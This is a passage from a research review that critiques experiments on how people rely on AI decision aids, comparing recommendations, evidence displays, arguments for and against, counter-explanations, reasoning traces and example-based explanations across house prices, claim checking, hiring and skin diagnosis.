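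The explanation-only display is a poor comparison, though, because its users had to guess which price class the bars were about. Many seem to have given up and judged the house from the six facts. Their 54 percent may therefore be close to what people would score with no aid, but the study had no unaided group to check this against. Part of the figure must be chance agreement.

The study also had no fourth group that saw the recommendation together with the evidence for every class. Such a group would have tested Miller's main claim more directly, by showing whether the recommendation does harm even when the rest of the evidence is available. Comparing the all-classes group with the recommendation group can't show this, because the all-classes group both saw evidence for every class and got no recommendation.

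### What the overreliance figure counts

The paper defines overreliance in two ways that don't agree. In words, it is the usual agreement with wrong advice. The printed formula is

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\sum_i (A_i = M_i = 0)}{\sum_i (1 - M_i)},$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the participant is right about house $i$ and 0 if not, and $M_i$ is the same for the program. This counts every house on which both were wrong, whether or not they gave the same answer. If the program's answer is "medium", the participant chooses "low" and the house is in the high class, the formula records overreliance even though the participant rejected the advice.

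The definitions would give the same result if there were only two classes, because there would be only one way to be wrong. With three classes, someone who guesses at random will be wrong on 67 percent of the houses that the program gets wrong, but will match its wrong answer on only 33 percent.

The all-classes group's 53 percent is therefore hard to interpret. If Le and colleagues used the formula, these participants chose the right answer for 47 percent of the houses where the program was wrong, which is better than guessing. If the researchers used the definition in words, the participants chose the program's wrong answer far more often than they would have by guessing. The group did better than the recommendation group on either reading, but we can't tell how often it chose the right answer when it avoided the program's wrong one.

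If the study used the formula, the results imply that participants were right on 54 percent of houses with a recommendation, 52 percent with only the explanation, and 61 percent with evidence for all classes. Under the other definition, these figures are upper limits.

The seven-point advantage of showing evidence over giving a recommendation depends on how often the program was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate program, the two displays would produce equally many right answers when the program was right about 76 percent of the time. With a program that was right 90 percent of the time, people would be right on 77 percent of houses with a recommendation and 73 percent with evidence for all classes. If some of those who rejected wrong advice picked the other wrong class, the break-even point would probably be lower than 76 percent. Above the break-even point, evaluative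 AI would be justified only by the kind of errors it prevents, since it would not produce more right answers.

### Confidence and effort

Le and colleagues base their claim of better decisions on the Brier score, which takes confidence into account:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i - A_i)^2.$$

$C_i$ is the probability the participant assigned to their answer for house $i$, and $N$ is the number of houses. Someone who is 80 percent sure adds 0.04 to the sum if they are right and 0.64 if they are wrong. The all-classes group scored 0.267, significantly better than the other two groups, though the difference was small.

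None of the groups did well. Someone who picked each house's class at random and always gave it a probability of one third would score about 0.22. Participants did worse than this because they were too sure of their wrong answers.

The choice of houses made such errors likely. The researchers picked twelve houses, three for each combination of the program being right or wrong and sure or unsure. The program counted as "sure" when it gave its answer a probability of at least about 91 percent. If those probabilities were accurate, it would normally be wrong in fewer than one in ten such cases, but in the experiment it was wrong in half of them. Participants who became confident because the evidence was strong therefore lost more than they would have with an ordinary mix of houses.

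The experiment didn't show the extra effort that Miller had expected. Participants who saw evidence for all classes had up to 18 weights to look at for each house, compared with six for the recommendation group, but the two groups took about the same time. Le and colleagues had predicted that the evidence group would be faster. The groups' ratings of difficulty, complexity, trust, control and willingness to use the aid often did not differ significantly.

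This is somewhat reassuring about effort, but it doesn't support the argument about control. Miller's audience overwhelmingly preferred Prudence in a thought experiment, but people who used a version of Prudence felt about as much in control as people who used Bluster. However, each participant used only one of the displays, so they couldn't compare them.

### Following the evidence to the wrong answer

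In a second experiment, Le and colleagues showed the same houses and displays to 95 new participants, who also had to explain each answer in writing. The researchers kept this experiment separate because having to give reasons can make people think harder. They sorted 1,031 usable explanations by whether the writer used the program's evidence or only the facts about the house and their own knowledge.

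On 10 of the 12 houses, the group that could see the evidence for all three classes cited it most often. People given a recommendation tended to check it against the facts about the house. One decided that the program was wrong because it had overlooked the house's age. People in the explanation-only group mostly ignored the unlabelled bars.

Showing evidence for every class also helped people notice when the answer was uncertain. For one house, "low" and "medium" both had a mixture of positive and negative weights. Several participants recognised that either could be right, and one chose "medium" because the age of the house counted heavily against "low". A recommendation alone, or evidence for only one class, would have hidden how close the two were. However, an aid could show this more simply by giving a probability for each class.

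For another house, every weight for "medium" was positive, while "high" had strong evidence against it. All participants chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this *deceptive evidence*, although nobody designed it to deceive.

People may over-rely on an aid even when it gives no recommendation. When nearly all the bars favour one class, the program's answer is obvious. If that answer is wrong, people can follow the evidence to it just as they would have followed a recommendation, and they may feel that they worked it out themselves.

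Le and colleagues conclude that future aids need more trustworthy evidence. Such evidence would help if the weights were wrong, for example because the program had counted the same information twice. But even accurate weights sometimes favour the wrong class. In the worked example, the evidence gives "high" a probability of 60 percent, so about 40 in 100 such houses will belong to another class.

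To recognise an exceptional house, the user needs information the program lacks, such as a recent renovation. Participants saw only the six facts the program used, so they could add only general knowledge. An estate agent who had visited the house could correct the evidence much more effectively. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much evaluative AI could help the experts Miller has in mind, though experts could also use their extra information to reject a bad recommendation.

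### From houses to skin lesions

Le and colleagues later added an experiment on skin-cancer diagnosis using a web application called EvaSkan. This task is closer to the uses Miller proposes. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of this kind, which finds visual features in an image and calculates their weight of evidence for each diagnosis.

Participants assess 16 images of skin lesions, eight with a recommendation and its evidence and eight with evidence for whichever diagnosis they select. For each image, they rate the likelihood of seven diagnoses from 0 to 100. Afterwards they compare the two displays on four scales from −5 to 5, and the researchers interview them about the quality of the evidence and anything they noticed in the images. *Domain 2*, the online supplement for this experiment, gives the design but no results.

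Every participant uses both displays, so their preferences should be more informative than the ratings in the house-price experiment. The interviews may also show whether people with medical experience notice evidence that the program missed or got wrong.

Three of the seven features are forms of irregular pigmentation, and two of those have the same name. If all three respond to the same dark patch, the display may count it three times, like the kitchen in the house example. Another feature is hair, which Le and colleagues used as their example of evidence that a clinician should ignore. A dermatologist can easily disregard it, but a beginner may not know to.

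Images also add a source of error that the house display did not have, because the program has to detect a "whitish veil" in a photograph before weighting it, whereas the age of a house comes from a record. EvaSkan highlights the relevant area and shows five other images with the same feature. This lets users check whether the veil is there, but they can't tell from the image whether the program has given it the right weight.

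## Whether seeing both sides helps people tell right advice from wrong

A two-sided display may reduce overreliance by helping people recognise bad advice, or only by making them less willing to agree with the aid. If it only makes them less willing to agree, a plain warning not to trust the aid might work just as well with much less reading.

In the house-price experiment, people followed right advice more often than wrong advice by about 22 percentage points when they saw evidence for every class, and by 8 points when they saw a recommendation. The larger gap suggests that they could better tell right advice from wrong, although it is unclear what the overreliance figure counts. A raw gap can also mislead, because someone who agrees with nearly everything can't have a large one. The score $d'$ from signal detection theory accounts for this. Here it covers all of a person's answers, including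 those they would have given without the aid, so even unaided people can score above zero.

### Arguments for and against a claim

An early experiment with a language model suggests that seeing both sides mostly makes people less willing to agree with the aid. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others, using facts from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 received ten Wikipedia passages with each claim and judged 78 percent of the claims correctly.

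One group saw GPT-3.5's verdict with a paragraph of reasons. Another saw no verdict, only two paragraphs side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The other groups saw the claim alone, the Wikipedia passages, or the passages together with the verdict and its reasons. The table shows how often people's answers matched GPT-3.5's verdict, including in the groups that did not see it.

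| Display | Matched when it was right | Matched when it was wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Verdict with reasons | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| Passages, verdict and reasons | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |

When GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, people who saw arguments for both sides were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people who saw the verdict and its reasons. But when the verdict was right, people who saw both arguments were 14 percentage points less accurate than the other group. The two groups had almost the same $d'$, a measure of how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones. The second argument therefore seems to have made people less inclined to accept GPT-3.5's answer without making them better at telling when to accept it. With only 16 people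 per group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in $d'$.

GPT-3.5 was right often enough that the caution lowered accuracy overall. Over 100 claims, people who saw both arguments would lose about 11 right answers and gain about 5. At these rates, the two-sided display would do better only if GPT-3.5 were right less than 60 percent of the time.

The passages gave people facts to check, and people had a higher $d'$ with them than with the two arguments, though Si and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the verdict and its reasons.

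### Reasons for and against an exam answer

An experiment from May 2026 gave a more favourable result, using problems that most participants could not solve. Each person saw eight physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from a set based on India's engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. Participants decided whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

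One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the working it writes out before answering, and a third saw the answer with a short summary of that trace. A fourth saw an argument for the answer that a model wrote afterwards, and a fifth saw reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | $d'$ | False trust |
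|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 44% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 41% |

People who saw both sides accepted 57 percent of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. General suspicion can't explain this, because it would not have led people to accept more right answers.

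Judging by acceptance rates, people told right answers from wrong ones better (they had a higher $d'$) with every display than with the bare answer, and the reasoning trace helped as much as the two-sided display. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that only the two-sided display improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. People did accept the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided display. Compared with the one-sided argument, it lowered acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and of wrong ones by 11, so some of its advantage over that display came from making people more cautious about accepting any answer.

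These differences are also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 25 people, each judging four right answers and four wrong ones. With so few judgements, a difference of 7 points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

The two-sided display may help some people more than others. Participants who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged correctly 64 percent of the time when they saw both sides and 47 percent when they saw only the answer. Those who already knew the solution did better with only the answer, judging correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent with both sides. This group was small, but the result is plausible because someone who knows the answer has little to gain from a list of possible objections to it.

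### What false trust measures

The last column in the table is the researchers' main measure of harm. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the aid is right with probability $a$, and people accept a share $f_r$ of its right answers and $f_w$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-a)\,f_w}{a\,f_r + (1-a)\,f_w}.$$

False trust is useful for someone who has just accepted an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. But it depends heavily on how many of the aid's answers were wrong, so a low figure may mean only that the aid was good. When people saw reasons for and against and half the answers were wrong, false trust was 41 percent. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 75 percent of the time, it would be 19 percent, and with one that was right 90 percent of the time, 7 percent. For someone who accepted every answer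 without reading it, the figures in these three cases would be 50, 25 and 10 percent.

False trust also does not count the right answers that people reject. A person who accepts only one answer has no false trust if that answer is right, even after rejecting every other right answer.

The results for reasoning traces show that similar false trust rates can hide a large difference in how often people accept wrong answers. The published figures imply that people accepted about 84 percent of wrong answers when they rated the trace as helpful and about 22 percent when they rated it as unhelpful. Yet false trust was 44 percent in the first case and 36 percent in the second. When people found the trace unhelpful, they also accepted far fewer right answers, and more of the answers they saw were wrong.

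### Evidence on request

In a 2024 experiment, Kornowicz tested the part of the proposal that Miller considers most important, letting people choose when to look at the evidence and giving them no recommendation. The 375 participants, all in Germany, estimated the likelihood that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age, education and number of children. A simple statistical model supplied the advice, and GPT-4o described the model's evidence in text alongside the bar charts.

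| Group | People | Brier score (lower is better) | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| All evidence shown | 64 | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| No aid | 62 | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The group that could request evidence had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 that someone would get by answering "50 percent" every time. Kornowicz had predicted that this group would make the best estimates. But the five groups did not differ significantly.

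The gap between the best and worst groups is about three times its standard error, based on the averages and spreads, so the recommendation may really have worked better than evidence on request. But this is the largest gap among ten possible pairs, and each person's score is based on only four estimates. People in the on-request group either opened the same evidence that another group saw automatically, or skipped some of it and worked more like the group without an aid. Their average should therefore have fallen between those two groups' averages, 0.185 and 0.200, but it was worse than both. This may be due to chance, unless the buttons themselves did some harm.

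Of the 91 people who had to request the evidence, 57 (63 percent) opened both sides every time. They usually opened the two sides within a few seconds of each other, so they don't seem to have done what Miller hopes people will do, which is to form a hypothesis and then look for evidence against it.

Afterwards, everyone described how they had decided. People without an aid named an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, while the groups with an aid averaged 1.6 to 2.0. Kornowicz suggests that people handed some of their thinking to the aid. That is plausible, but people with an aid could also write about the aid itself, and a short description written after the task may leave out much of what they considered. People who saw the evidence named no more characteristics than those who saw only a number, so the evidence does not appear to have drawn their attention back to the details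 of the case.

### Why the house-price result was different

Le and colleagues found that showing people evidence for every class led to better Brier scores than giving them a recommendation, but Kornowicz did not find this. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | House prices | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Possible answers | 3 price classes | Above or below the median |
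| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| Evidence on the screen at first | For the "low" class | None, in the on-request group |
| Form of the evidence | Bars | Bars and text |
| How often the program was right | 6 of 12 houses | 15 of 20 people |
| Basic pay | £4 | £3 |
| Bonus | £2 for nine or more right answers | Up to £6, rising with accuracy |

The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the program's accuracy. When half of the recommendations are wrong, hiding them helps considerably, but in the house-price experiment this benefit would disappear if the program were right about 76 percent of the time. Kornowicz's program was right 75 percent of the time, so based on the house-price experiment we would expect hiding its recommendations to make little difference. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed and a Brier score also reflects confidence.

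The income program was also not much more accurate than the participants. For the 20 people whose incomes it judged in the experiment, its probabilities had a Brier score of 0.178, compared with 0.200 for participants working alone (lower is better). Of those unaided participants, 44 percent scored better than the program did, so its evidence could not have helped people very much.

The default display may have helped the house-price group. According to Kornowicz, the group's screen opened with evidence for the lowest class, so they saw some evidence without having to ask. In the income experiment, people could ignore the evidence entirely. The default could have drawn the house-price group into using the display, but it could also have anchored them on a low price.

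Higher payment doesn't seem to explain why evidence did worse in the second experiment. The bonus was up to £1.50 per income estimate, compared with about 17 pence per house, which should have given people more reason to study the evidence. But they had only four cases and so little time to learn how to use the evidence, which may have offset the effect of the higher bonus.

Kornowicz's design improves on the house-price experiment by including a group that saw both the recommendation and the evidence for and against. If recommendations stop people from using evidence well, this group should have done worse than the group that saw the same evidence alone. Its average was slightly worse (0.201 compared with 0.185), but the difference was about the size of its standard error. This offers very little support for Miller's view that the recommendation itself is the problem.

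Kornowicz did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so the averages and response times don't show whether people became better at spotting errors. Each participant had four cases and would have seen only about one wrong recommendation on average.

### Reasons against, when trust is high

If two-sided displays make people more cautious, an aid could show them only when people are not cautious enough. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026; first published in 2025) tested this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients.

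Each person worked through 30 cases with a simulated aid. For each case, they answered alone, saw the aid's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 10. One version of the aid was right 71 percent of the time and gave accurate confidence figures. A second version, used only with lay people, was right 64 percent of the time and overstated its confidence.

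Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted a diagnosis. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of the right diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

In one group, people whose last trust rating was above 8 saw a *counter-explanation* with the next recommendation. This short text, written by GPT-4o, supported the recommendation but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. When trust was this high, overreliance was 10 to 23 percent lower than in a group that never saw counter-explanations, and final decisions were 8 to 20 percent more accurate. The results favoured counter-explanations for both the doctors and the lay people.

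People who saw a counter-explanation in every case gained less. When they used the overconfident aid and their trust was high, they even did worse than people who never saw one. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when every case includes one.

The headline claim of "up to 38%" less inappropriate reliance comes from a different part of the study, in which people saw a text supporting the recommendation when their trust was below 5. When trust was high and people saw counter-explanations, the reduction was 19 to 36 percent.

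Both figures refer to the sum of two rates, the share of wrong advice that people switched to and the share of right advice that they refused. Both rates count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the aid's. The sum can reach 200 percent and weights the two rates equally, even if right advice is far more common, so a 38 percent reduction in it doesn't mean 38 percent fewer wrong decisions. The reduction also applies only to moments of low trust. The sum fell with counter-explanations too, so people did not simply avoid wrong advice by rejecting just as much right advice.

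This is some evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong, but the groups compared may not be equivalent. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to groups at random, then compared only the moments when trust was high. Since the texts can change how much people later trust the aid, the high-trust moments in each group may come from different kinds of people. Some people also contributed many more of these moments than others. When the researchers scored each person separately, most groups had fewer than five people with enough cases at high or low trust to calculate a score.

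Some of the benefit may have come from slowing down. In another experiment, people with high trust in the aid relied on it more appropriately when they had to wait ten seconds before their final answer, even without seeing any reasons. People who saw supporting texts had to wait 15 seconds, and those who saw counter-explanations probably did too.

An everyday aid would also need a measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating this from the record of right and wrong answers, and none reliably detected moments of high or low trust. Without a better method, users would have to keep reporting how much they trust the aid.

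### When a weak case looks like a strong one

A display that always gives arguments for both sides can make a weak case look as strong as a good one. A user who knows nothing about a claim and finds both arguments equally convincing can only guess, and will be right about half the time. The user would be right more often by following the verdict of a model that is right 78 percent of the time, but the display hides that verdict.

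This seems to have happened to some of Si and colleagues' participants. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. GPT-3.5 ranked him third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it. Both arguments had the same confident tone and gave the same total of 2,326 wins. The correct rank is fifth, but a reader could not have learned this by comparing the arguments.

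The two paragraphs at least show the reader what to look up. Someone who saw only the argument for the claim would have had no reason to doubt the ranking in particular. Showing both arguments may therefore be much more useful when people can open the sources, but Si and colleagues' participants saw them without the passages.

Careful readers can reject some other weak arguments without knowing the subject. For example, GPT-3.5 had to argue against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It treated proposals for future missions as visits, and Neptune's 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13".

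In about 42 percent of the explanations people gave for their decisions, they compared how convincing the two sides were. One wrote that the supporting argument seemed to be "trying too hard to make the claim true". In another 27 percent, they noticed that both arguments supported the same answer, because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue the side it was assigned.

Seeing both sides may become less helpful as models improve, because a model that can write a sensible defence of any answer will leave fewer clumsy arguments for readers to notice. Researchers' instructions to the model also matter. Srinivasan and Thomason told GPT-4o to write a convincing reason why an answer might be wrong, even if it was right. One correct answer was that water dissolves salts because its molecules are strongly polar. GPT-4o objected that low pH could help some salts dissolve. A chemist would recognise this as a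 side issue, but a participant choosing between "strong polarity" and "low pH" might not.

The reasons against the exam answers could be even weaker. For one correctly solved integral, they were mostly mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to divide by two, with no sign that the model had made any of them. Someone could raise the same objections to almost any correct calculation.

Weight-of-evidence displays avoid some of this, because their bars show how strong each fact is and the two sides don't have to fill equal space. The evidence shown can still favour a wrong answer, as the deceptive evidence did in the house-price experiment.

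Another option is to show an opposing argument only when there is some support for it. Srinivasan and Thomason did this in a final experiment with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which attempted each science question ten times. It recommended its most frequent answer and reported the share of attempts that gave that answer as its confidence. When a user's trust was high, the aid also showed the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, if there was one.

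When their trust was high, people using this aid switched to wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people who saw only the recommendation and its confidence. Each group had only 30 people, and the comparison again covers only moments of high trust. Also, if Llama-3.1-8B made the same mistake in all ten attempts, the user would see a confidence of 100 percent and no argument against the wrong answer.

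## How people weigh the display against their own intuition

When a display gives no sign that the recommendation is wrong, users can catch the error only with their own knowledge. Much of that knowledge is *intuition*, the judgement a person forms from the case and from prior knowledge, without the aid. Suppose a program predicts that a truck driver earns less than $50,000 a year. The user may already have an answer in mind because they know how well some haulage jobs pay. They may know which facts matter and notice that the program gave too little weight to the driver's long hours. Or they may suspect that the program is unreliable for this case because it has been wrong about similar people.

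### Three reasons to overrule an aid

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) observed all three when they asked 26 people to think aloud while using a decision aid (*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*). Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 from facts such as age, education and occupation. The other half read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Everyone worked through 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a statistical model's recommendations, 10 of which were right.

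Each participant saw two kinds of explanation, with eight cases for each kind. A *feature-based explanation* used bars or coloured highlights to show how much each fact or word counted towards the recommendation. An *example-based explanation* showed the two most similar cases from the program's training data, with the program's answer and the right answer for each.

Participants with a strong view of the answer often ignored the program, as one did in the case of a truck driver. Those with a weak view studied the explanation more closely and tended to follow the recommendation if they found nothing wrong with it. Others used what they knew about particular facts, such as one who doubted the answer "professor" for an adjunct clinical lecturer because the program had given weight to "university" but not to "adjunct". Participants also doubted the program when it had been wrong on both similar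 cases.

None of these reasons guarantees a better decision. Participants still gave a wrong final answer about a third of the time when their first answer was wrong and the recommendation was right. This figure comes from a table that combines the two tasks.

| Situation | Right final answers, feature-based | Right final answers, example-based |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, aid wrong | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
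| Both wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| First answer wrong, aid right | 25 of 35 (71%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Both right | 89 of 95 (94%) | 88 of 88 (100%) |
| All cases | 130 of 208 (62.5%) | 148 of 208 (71%) |

Participants working alone were right about 61 percent of the time, and feature-based explanations hardly improved on that. With example-based explanations, participants did better than they or the program did alone. Some of this gain came from cases where both the participant and the program had been wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance scores leave out these cases.

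The think-aloud recordings suggest why the feature-based explanations did less well. Coloured words drew people's attention away from the biography, and one participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue". Some participants gave up a right answer because they felt unsure and the explanation seemed reasonable. In four biography cases, participants disagreed with the highlighted words but followed the wrong recommendation anyway. People also objected to small details in the bars and highlights, such as the exact weight of a person's occupation. In six cases, participants abandoned a right answer that the program also recommended, mostly because of objections like these.

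Participants didn't recognise which kind of explanation helped them more. Eleven preferred feature-based explanations and ten preferred examples, but seven of those eleven had done better with examples.

### A record of errors on similar cases

Most of the examples' advantage on wrong advice came when the program had also been wrong on both similar cases. This happened in 23 of the 78 cases with wrong advice and example-based explanations, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of those 23. In the other 55, they were right only 14 times (25 percent), little better than the 21 percent they achieved on wrong advice with feature-based explanations.

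Examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by showing people the program's record on similar cases. This record was very informative, because whenever the program was wrong on both examples, its recommendation was also wrong. A designer could make the program automatically withhold its recommendation in those cases.

The evidence is limited because only 13 people did each task, and many had experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them more careful than usual. No group saw the recommendation without an explanation, so the study can't show whether feature-based explanations were worse than none.

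A larger experiment tested examples without this record. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify the species of bird in 12 photographs. Participants had a reference picture of each species, gave a first answer, saw an AI program's recommendation, and answered again. The program was right on seven of the photographs. Some participants also saw the image regions that had influenced the program, two similar images from its training data, or both. The researchers left the similar images unlabeled so that both kinds of explanation would contain the same information.

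| Display | Own errors corrected after right advice | Right answers kept against wrong advice | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 41% | 89% | 0.99 |
| Feature-based | 33% | 84% | 0.55 |
| Example-based | 49% | 79% | 0.79 |
| Both | 50% | 73% | 0.61 |

People who saw similar images followed right advice more often than people who saw highlighted regions, but they gave up more right answers than people who saw only the recommendation. We would expect this if the images persuaded people whether or not the program was right. The groups were about equally accurate, at 63 to 67 percent. The averages imply that people were best at telling right advice from wrong when they saw no explanation. The $d'$ values, which measure this ability, are rough because the researchers gave a score of 50 percent to anyone who had no cases to count.

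The missing labels are a likely reason why examples had a much smaller effect here than in the think-aloud study. Two photographs of similar-looking birds make a recommendation look plausible, but without labels people can't tell that the program got those birds wrong too. The tasks and participants also differed between the studies, so this explanation needs a direct test in which only some people see the labels.

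Casolin and colleagues also found that people can understand an aid without knowing when to trust it. In a second part of the experiment, participants guessed the program's answer from its explanation. When the program was wrong and both similar images showed the species it had recommended, people guessed its answer correctly 34 percentage points more often from the images than from highlights. Yet in the first part, people who saw images were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong recommendation.

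### Knowledge the aid doesn't have

In the experiments above, users had the same information about each case as the aid. At work, people often have information that the aid lacks, such as how a job candidate behaved in an interview. This should be the easiest kind of information to weigh against a recommendation, particularly if users know that the aid lacks it.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, created this situation with 752 people acting as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 20 candidates, each once before and once after seeing advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For another 20 candidates, they also saw a rating for personality fit. The researchers told them that Gemini did not have this rating.

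The right answers came from a formula that gave personality fit the largest weight, 1.5. If the formula used unscaled ratings, each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of hiring by about 4.5. A candidate with a fit of 1 would then have had one-twentieth the odds of an otherwise identical candidate with a fit of 3, but Gemini would have given both the same recommendation.

Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others first watched either one or three lines of Gemini's reasoning appear on the screen.

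| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Gemini, fit unknown | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with Gemini, fit known | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing fit, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants sensibly agreed with Gemini less often once they knew the candidate's fit. But those who saw its reasoning agreed about 4 points more often than those who didn't, even though reasoning about education and experience told them nothing about fit. The long version increased agreement no more than the short one. (The paper calls agreement "trust", but it is reliance in the sense used here.)

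"Crowds out" is a strong description of this effect, since people who saw the reasoning still gained 82 to 89 percent as much from knowing the fit as people who didn't see it. Part of the difference may also come from the first 20 candidates, when people and Gemini had the same information. The researchers report that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate there, so their gains were measured from a higher starting point. The rise in agreement when fit was known is better evidence that the reasoning drew people away from what only they knew.

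People also had little to check in Gemini's reasoning. In the experiment with Indian exam questions, readers of a reasoning trace could look for a mistake in the calculation. In the hiring task, the reasoning could be sound and still lead to the wrong answer because it left out the most important fact. Participants had to notice what was missing and estimate how much it mattered, with only ten past decisions to learn from. An experienced manager might find this easier.

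### Lay people and physicians

People who know more about a subject should have better intuitions to weigh against an explanation. In the skin-diagnosis experiment that Digital Health Insights described, wrong advice misled lay people much more than physicians. However, the full paper shows that the two groups did very different tasks, so the gap may not be due to knowledge alone.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image classifier gave a recommendation for each photograph, and ten of the 12 were right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working without the aid.

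| Display | Right advice | Wrong advice | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped people most when the classifier was right also harmed them most when it was wrong. GPT-4V's explanations raised overall accuracy most because the classifier was usually right. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate classifier, the explanations would still do better than the recommendation alone as long as the classifier was right more than about 58 percent of the time. The similar images always had the diagnosis the classifier recommended, so they could only support it. They had the same effect as the explanations, but weaker, as in the bird experiment.

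GPT-4V rarely invented visual signs. More often, it applied vague criteria, such as asymmetry, to features that were only partly present. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT's institute for medical engineering (IMES), reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

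The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task because they had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with hundreds of skin diseases to choose from. Without the aid, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. The aid raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the recommendation alone and 17.7 points with GPT-4V's explanation, though this difference could be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy changed by about 2 points at most. These figures imply a gain of roughly 27 points when the advice was right.

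Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, but their result doesn't show how often physicians followed it. The physicians' accuracy was only 11.5 percent, so wrong advice could not lower it much. A physician who would have made a wrong diagnosis anyway could switch to the aid's wrong diagnosis without any change in accuracy.

The physicians rejected a lot of correct advice. The aid was right about 80 percent of the time, yet their top diagnosis was right in only 33 percent of cases after they had seen its answer. The right disease was among their three diagnoses in about 60 percent of cases. Many seem to have added the aid's answer to their list but kept their own diagnosis at the top.

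The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. The students relied on the aid more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They were about 7 percentage points more likely to be "deferential", which the researchers defined as being right only when the aid was right. This label is unreliable for a task this hard, because each person saw only two or three wrong recommendations. A physician who ignored the aid and was right 11.5 percent of the time would get all of those cases wrong about three times out of four, and would then count as deferential if they got any of the other cases right.

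*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, claims that the effect "fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training". The comparison with students supports some effect of training, but the groups did different tasks, so we can't judge how large that effect is. A better test would give physicians cases they usually diagnose correctly and count how often wrong advice changed their minds.

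### Forming a judgement first

If seeing the aid's answer weakens people's own judgement, they could give their own answer before seeing it, as in a two-step experiment. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people to make them think a decision through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

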